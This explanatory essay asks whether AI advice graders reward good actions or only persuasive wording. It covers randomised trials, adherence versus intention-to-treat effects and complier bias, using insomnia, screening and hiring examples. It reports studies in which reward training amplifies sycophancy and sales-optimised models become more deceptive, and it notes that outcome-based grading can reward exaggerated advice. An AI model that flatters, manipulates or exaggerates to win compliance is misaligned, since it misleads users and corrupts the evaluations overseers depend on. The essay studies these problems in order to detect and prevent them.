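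Deciding what counts as wording is difficult. Sources can help people reject wrong answers, even though a source or a warning may look like decoration. The rewriting model may also correct a mistake without anyone noticing. A clear list doesn't show whether people would have understood the original. Many participants in Bean and colleagues' study couldn't pick out the right diagnosis from a conversation that contained it.

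Randomising the wording while holding the action fixed avoids some of these problems, because the people in the trial receive complete replies. Earlier, randomised wording served as an instrument for estimating what an action does. Here its purpose is to stop style and content from varying together. The developer writes each action in both a plain and a persuasive version, then chooses among all the combinations at random. With the two actions from the bottom row of the first table, the gains in recovery are:

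| Action | Plain wording (40% follow) | Persuasive wording (90% follow) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points | 8 | 18 |
| Adds 10 points | 4 | 9 |

The original log compared only the 8-point gain with the 9-point gain. The full trial shows that the better action produces twice the gain with either wording. A grader with good judgement should score that action higher in both columns, while a style grader would give both actions in a column the same score. Persuasive wording also makes the actions easier to compare, because detecting the 9-point difference between them would take about 480 people per group, compared with about 2,450 for the 4-point difference with plain wording.

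It is hard to change the tone of advice without changing the advice. "Give up coffee" is more forceful than "try to drink a little less coffee", but it also recommends a different action. Persuasive wording may also win over people who had good reasons to refuse, as in the example of the unrecorded condition. Developers shouldn't test how many people they can flatter into taking an action until they know the action is safe.

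The developer can also estimate how the score relates to adherence. In the bottom row of the first table, the covariance between score and adherence is 0.5 and the average gain from following the advice is 15 points, so persuasion contributes 7.5. The total is only 1, so the grader's skill must be negative. The developer can't get the average gain from adherence records alone, but a randomised group without advice would help, under the assumptions of the instrumental-variable method.

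Self-reported adherence could distort the result, since people who enjoyed the flattery may be more likely to say they followed the advice. The calculation also counts advice as persuasive when people followed it because it was easy, so the developer should repeat the calculation separately for different wordings of the same action.

Harmful advice is the clearest test of whether a grader rewards persuasive wording. A grader that does so scores persuasive harmful advice above plain advice, whether harmful or good, while a grader with good judgement gives all harmful advice a low score. But ordinary logs contain few examples of harmful advice. In the UK trial, 22 of 2,302 participants would have received a potentially harmful message, but a filter blocked all of those messages, so nobody knows how the participants would have responded.

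Developers can't deliberately send people harmful advice to test whether a grader rewards persuasive wording, but they can use questions with known answers, as Jones and colleagues did, or replies that doctors have already judged, like those in Shekar and colleagues' study. A useful grader should separate accurate from inaccurate answers far better than the public did (95% and 87%). These tests reveal a preference for style, but they compare the grader with an answer key or experts, so they don't show whether its scores predict what happens in people's lives.

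### Training a model on the grader's scores

Developers also use graders to train the models that give advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that shows what a preference for persuasion does in training. They consider a common method in which a model learns to earn a higher reward $r$ without moving too far from its original behaviour. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly it pursues the reward. In the ideal case, for replies to any given prompt, training changes the average of any measurable feature $g$ by

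$$E_{\text{trained}}[g] - E_{\text{original}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}(g, e^{\beta r})}{E[e^{\beta r}]} \approx \beta\,\text{Cov}(g,r),$$

where the right-hand side uses the original model's replies and the approximation holds for small $\beta$.

If the reward is the grader's score and the feature is $p\tau$, the change in outcomes is roughly $\beta\,\text{Cov}(S,p\tau)$. The outcome test measures this same covariance, so light training on a grader that passes the test should improve outcomes. But the average worth of the recommended actions changes by about $\beta\,\text{Cov}(S,\tau)$, which is zero for a style grader, so all of the improvement from training on that grader comes from persuading more people.

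In the earlier log, 80% of actions add 10 points and 20% subtract 10. Half of the replies are persuasive, and a style grader scores them 1 point higher than the plain ones on a rescaled scoring system.

| Training strength $\beta$ | Persuasive replies | Average gain (points) | Average loss from harmful advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.8 | 7.9 |
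| 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 8.8 |

A developer who watched only average outcomes would see steady improvement, even though the model would still recommend a harmful action one time in five and more people would take it. Training on a grader that judged actions correctly could have removed the harmful advice and raised the average gain to 7 points without changing the wording.

Choosing the best of several drafts has a similar effect and requires no training. If half of a model's drafts are persuasive and a style grader picks the best of four, the user gets a persuasive one 94% of the time.

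Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people whose preferences the reward model learns from. If those people prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and training then amplifies the preference. In the experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward than correction, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up.

Rewarding adherence directly is even riskier. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to write sales pitches that simulated customers would choose. Llama's new pitches won about 56% of contests against its old ones. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.4% with one training method and 2.6% with another. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in its detailed results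 these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low starting point.

Training on people's choices doesn't always make a model less honest. When the models wrote social media posts to attract engagement, disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% of Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's. The training did make Llama more persuasive to real people, who preferred the product descriptions it wrote after training in 520 of 925 comparisons.

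Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing during training whenever a reply agrees with the user. A developer could penalise flattery or unjustified certainty in the same way. The developer would need a reliable way to detect each feature, and a model might learn to persuade people in some other way that the penalty doesn't cover. The penalty could also reduce the encouragement that helps people keep to a difficult but worthwhile programme. Even with a perfect penalty, the grader couldn't identify which programmes are worthwhile.

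## Should a grader be judged by advice given or advice followed?

Penalising flattery assumes that some ways of getting people to act deserve no credit. A developer must also decide whether a grader should credit advice for getting people to act at all. In the invented insomnia trial, that decision determines which advice should score higher. The sleep programme (advice A) helps people more if they do it, but telling people to cut down on caffeine (advice B) produces more recoveries.

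### The case for predicting the effect of giving advice

One argument for judging a grader by advice given is that an adviser controls what they recommend, but not whether the person follows it. A strict sleep schedule may be the best treatment for insomnia, but recommending it to someone with a newborn baby is bad advice because they probably can't follow it. On this view, a grader should predict the effect of giving the advice to people like the one asking, whether or not they follow it (the intention-to-treat effect). A developer can check that prediction in a randomised trial without measuring adherence or guessing how the advice would work for people who never act on it.

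*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which covers systems that advise drivers and households, models a person's action as a random response to the recommendation and the situation. The value of a recommended acceleration or thermostat setting therefore depends on what the person does in response.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out what this implies for people who make a series of decisions. Each person has a usual way of deciding, called the baseline policy. At every step, the person follows the algorithm's recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what they would usually do:

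$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

The designer chooses the recommendations $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, but should choose them to get the best results from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, which is what people actually do. The model doesn't specify why people depart from the advice.

Here is a medical version of their main example, with invented numbers. A clinician usually prescribes an old drug, and 60% of patients recover. With a new drug, 70% recover if the clinician halves the dose after a week. But the clinician isn't used to the new drug and out of habit would leave the dose unchanged, in which case only 20% recover. The best decisions are to prescribe the new drug and then halve the dose. If the clinician follows each recommendation with probability $\theta$, the recovery rate is

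$$(1-\theta)\,60\% + \theta\,[\theta\,70\% + (1-\theta)\,20\%].$$

| Chance of following each recommendation | Recommend the new drug, then half the dose | Recommend the old drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 64.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 54% | 60% |
| 40% | 52% | 60% |

When adherence is below 80%, recommending the best decisions is worse than recommending what the clinician already does, because the clinician may follow one recommendation and ignore the next.

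Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this can happen at any level of adherence between 0% and 100%, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Advice designed for the actual level of adherence never does worse than the baseline, and its results never get worse as adherence rises. The best advice changes in jumps as adherence rises, and it matches the best decisions once adherence is high enough. A designer who knows only a range for the adherence level $\theta$ can protect against the worst case by designing for the lowest value.

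The effect of ignoring adherence depends on people's habits. In a simulation of drug dosing, ignoring it lost up to 6.5% of the achievable result when doctors habitually gave low doses, but almost nothing when they habitually gave high ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a field experiment by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends box sizes to workers. Changing the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule reduced nonadherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

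However, the theorem doesn't explain why advice B beats advice A. If decisions don't affect one another and people follow every recommendation at the same rate, the best decision is also the best advice, because low adherence shrinks every gain in the same proportion. B wins because people are more likely to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow for this in an extension, where the probability of following, $\theta_a$, depends on the recommended action. For a single decision, the value of recommending action $a$ is then

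$$v(\text{base}) + \theta_a\,[v(a) - v(\text{base})],$$

where $v$ is the average outcome of an action. Applied to the insomnia trial, this puts B one point ahead, as before.

### Advice designed around people's mistakes

Even for a single decision, the best advice can differ from the best action if people already know part of the answer. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess show this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* with a hiring game, in which they asked 1,083 people online to decide which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. Participants could see the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E.

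Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, and participants knew that every engineer was good. Only one of the other three was good, so the "complementary" algorithm recommended against hiring type E, on the assumption that participants would ignore this advice when the applicant was an engineer.

| Help that participants received | Correct decisions | Departures from recommendations |
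|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Algorithm designed to decide alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The complementary algorithm worked better even though participants followed its recommendations less often. A grader that rewarded adherence would have scored the worse algorithm higher, so rewarding advice that people follow is different from predicting the effect of giving it.

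McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the value of a recommendation depends on how much it helps when it changes someone's decision. The average effect of the recommended action across all cases can be misleading. Their analysis assumes the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, as instrumental-variable estimates do.

Designing an algorithm from data requires more assumptions. If the data cover only unaided decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people are at least as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right. They also assume that having an algorithm doesn't make people's own decisions worse. If a trial has tested several algorithms, they can instead assume that people's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on what else the algorithm recommends.

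Their experiment casts doubt on that last assumption. For each personality type, they chose the recommendation that had led to the most correct decisions in any version of the game. If the assumption held, the combined algorithm should have done at least as well as every version tested. But it was identical to a version that had achieved only 78.8%. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, but participants probably also responded to the algorithm as a whole. If so, a grader that scores one reply at a time can't fully predict the effect of giving that reply.

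### The case for judging the recommended action

Adherence depends on more than the advice itself. At Penda's clinics, clinicians left far fewer serious warnings unresolved after the network coached them and improved the tool. A grader that scored those warnings by the predicted effect of giving them would have had to rescore them within months, even if their content had not changed.

In an experiment reported in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), people's stated trust in an AI system broadly matched how often they followed its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that trust can rise or fall as people see more recommendations, and they suspect that designing advice around those changes would be intractable for complex decisions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* points out that how a person responds to advice may also depend on which other AI systems they consult.

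Changing how advice is delivered doesn't always change how closely people follow it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which 400 people chose pension investments, found no detectable difference in adherence between two AI models or between recommendations with and without a rationale. How far people ended up from the recommended portfolio depended mainly on how far away they had started.

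More seriously, grading advice by the predicted effect of giving it can reward dishonesty. Suppose someone saves £100 a month and should save £200, and people typically move halfway towards a recommended amount. The adviser gets the best average result by recommending £300. A grader that predicted results accurately would score this exaggeration above an honest recommendation of £200, although anyone who followed the advice fully would save £100 too much. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes how advisers choose recommendations strategically once they allow for partial adherence.

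Manipulation can also do harm that the measured outcome doesn't reflect. *Tailored to you* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships. A grader validated only on whether people slept better would miss such effects.

Finally, giving credit for adherence can favour people who find it easy to act. Zhou studied text messages reminding people in San Francisco to attend an interview required to keep their food benefits. When a limited number of reminders were sent where they would do the most good, white recipients gained more than others. This was almost entirely because they responded more to reminders; attending the interview was about equally valuable to the people selected in both groups. Zhou suggests that language barriers may explain some of the difference, and warns that this kind of targeting can reward people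 for being easier to nudge. If a grader scored advice to attend lower for people who struggle to attend, an adviser might stop giving them that advice when they need more help.

### Hard cases

The two approaches can give very different scores. The effects below are changes in recoveries per 100 people, with invented numbers.

| Advice | Effect of giving it | Effect if everyone acted on it |
|---|---|---|
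| Demanding treatment that adds 30 points; 2% follow | +0.6 | +30 |
| Easy habit that adds 1 point; 95% follow | +0.95 | +1 |
| Harmful action that subtracts 10 points, in a charming voice; 90% follow | −9 | −10 |
| The same harmful action, in plain words; 50% follow | −5 | −10 |
| Action that helps 80 people by 10 points and would harm 20 by 20 points; those 20 refuse | +8 | +4 |

Colonoscopy is a real example of an excellent but demanding option. It is the most reliable way to find bowel cancers and their precursors, according to *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Brenner and Hoffmeister, 2026), but it requires a thorough bowel cleansing. A stool test is much easier. *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?*, a German review, describes a Spanish trial that randomly offered 57,000 people one or the other. After 10 years, bowel cancer had killed 0.22% of people offered a colonoscopy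 and 0.24% of those offered regular stool tests. The review puts uptake at 20% for colonoscopy and 18–30% across rounds of stool tests.

A grader that predicted the effect of the offer should score the two about equally. One that judged the procedure itself could still prefer colonoscopy, because four in five people offered one never had it. The most useful response may be to change the advice. Heisser, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing colonoscopy‐based colorectal cancer screening by low‐barrier, low‐threshold pretesting*, simulated a programme that invites people to a colonoscopy but also offers a single, very sensitive stool test to identify who most needs one. Depending on the test's threshold, the three best versions prevented between 16% and 72% more cancers than inviting people straight to colonoscopy, though a trial is needed to confirm these simulated results. A developer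 is more likely to look for such a solution if separate scores show that the procedure is valuable and that few people will undergo it.

The easy habit beats the demanding treatment if everyone must get the same advice. But someone who would have done the treatment loses 29 points if given the easy advice. The adviser could avoid this by predicting which advice each person would follow, perhaps by asking how much they are willing to change. In the insomnia trial, giving advice A to the 20 people who would follow it and advice B to the 50 who would follow only B would produce 11 extra recoveries, compared with 7 from giving everyone B.

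A grader that predicts the effect of giving advice has an advantage when the advice is harmful. A grader that judges only the recommended action gives both wordings the same score, because they recommend the same action, although the charming one does almost twice as much damage. The first grader loses its advantage if it has learned from logs of mostly good advice to reward charm.

When experts rightly refuse advice, as in the table's last row, a grader of actions gives the advice too little credit unless the advice states its exceptions. But a developer can't assume that experts' refusals are right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode an algorithm 71% of the time. The overrides raised profits on products with growing sales but reduced profits by 5.8% overall. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex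 Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one AI system wrongly advised against good treatment plans, and participants' choices of those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In some conditions, the shift towards poor advice did not differ significantly in size from the shift towards good advice.

But if the system will soon act without a human in between, a developer first needs to judge the action for everyone it would affect, including the people who used to refuse it. In the hiring game, the complementary algorithm would be right only 72% of the time if it made the decisions itself, compared with 76% for the algorithm designed to decide alone. The complementary algorithm's advice against hiring type E worked because people ignored it for engineers. Likewise, automating the action in the table's last row would reduce the benefit from 8 recoveries to 4, because the 20 people it harms could no longer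 refuse.

### Separate scores for content and adherence

A developer could report two scores: one for how much good the action does, and another for how likely people are to take it. Multiplying them predicts the effect of giving the advice, but only for a named population:

$$\text{effect of giving } a \text{ to group } g \approx p_g(a)\,\mu_g(a).$$

Here $p_g(a)$ is the share of the group who would act because of the advice, and $\mu_g(a)$ is the average benefit if everyone in the group acted. Advice B would have the same content score at both clinics described earlier, but its adherence score would be half as high at the second. If adherence changes, the developer can update the adherence score and leave the content score unchanged.

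The product is accurate if the people who act because of the advice (the compliers) benefit about as much as the average person in the group. Zhou makes a similar assumption about people with the same recorded characteristics. If the compliers' average benefit is not close to the group's, the developer has to replace $\mu_g(a)$ with the compliers' average.

The assumption often fails. In the last row of the table, the product is 3.2 points, but the true effect is 8 because the 20 people whom the action would harm all refuse. If the developer can identify those 20, calculating the product separately for them and for the other 80 gives the right answer.

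The product can also be too high. *Invitation for FOBt screening and colorectal cancer mortality* (Blanks, Alison and Reeves, 2025) compared women in England who accepted an invitation to bowel cancer screening with women who declined. Those who declined had twice the risk of dying from bowel cancer and twice the risk of dying from any cause. Missing a bowel test can't explain much of the difference in overall mortality, so the women who declined were probably less healthy to begin with.

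Suppose that half of women invited to bowel cancer screening accept, and that without screening the cancer would kill 4 in 1,000 of those who accept and 8 in 1,000 of those who decline. If screening prevented a quarter of these deaths, screening everyone would save 1.5 lives per 1,000 women. Multiplying by 50% adherence predicts 0.75 lives saved per 1,000 women invited, but the true figure is 0.5 because the women who would benefit most decline.

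Zhou's reminder study suggests that the error can differ between groups. The rank correlation between how much people would benefit from the interview and how strongly they would respond to a reminder was 0.68 among white recipients and 0.45 among other recipients. Multiplying group averages would therefore tend to underestimate the value of reminders in both groups, possibly by different amounts.

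The developer can check the product of the two scores against the effect of giving the advice, as measured in a randomised trial in the named population. If they disagree, at least one score is wrong, the people who acted on the advice were unusual, or the advice affected people in some other way. If they agree, errors in the two scores could still have cancelled out, so the developer should also test the adherence score against what people did.

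### Feasibility and clarity, or pressure and flattery

People may follow advice because it is easy to understand and fits their lives, or because the adviser pressures or flatters them. A developer may want to credit only the first kind of adherence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately undermines honesty, transparency or autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction.

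An ordinary log can't separate the two because it records only that the person acted. Scoring the text for manipulation could help. The *CogManip* (2026) benchmark tests whether language models manipulate users in several kinds of conversation, including advice on purchases and life choices. In purchasing advice, for example, it checks whether the model presents information selectively. But such a score can't show whether a tactic caused anyone to act.

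A developer could also run an experiment that randomises a feature of the wording on questions with known answers, to test whether it helps people tell good advice from bad. Suppose that people follow 50% of both good and bad advice when it is plainly worded. Adding clearer reasons might raise this to 70% for good advice and lower it to 30% for bad advice, while adding flattery might raise both to 70%. A log that contained only good advice could not be used to distinguish the two features, because people would follow 70% of the advice in either case.

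This test doesn't work for feasibility, because making an action easier can also increase adherence to bad advice. To measure feasibility, the developer could change the action and keep the tone fixed, for example by splitting the sleep programme into two stages. The easier version may do less good, so it needs its own content score. Asking people why they didn't follow the original advice would help identify obstacles such as cost or lack of time. It would be less useful to ask followers whether flattery influenced them, since they may not have noticed its effect.

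Another experiment could test whether users still follow advice after seeing the manipulative tactics in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes such tactics in a language model's messages. A developer could show a random half of users this kind of warning before they act. If they followed the advice less often than the other half, some adherence probably depended on people not noticing the tactics. But warnings can make people suspicious of anything, so the developer would also need to test them on messages without manipulative tactics.

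A simpler option is to define the adherence score as the share of people who would follow a plain, honest version of the advice. Advice that is hard to follow would still score lower, but flattery and exaggeration would not raise the score. The developer could test clarity separately by asking readers to explain what the original message advised. The main drawback is that the score would underestimate how many people would follow the advice with good support.
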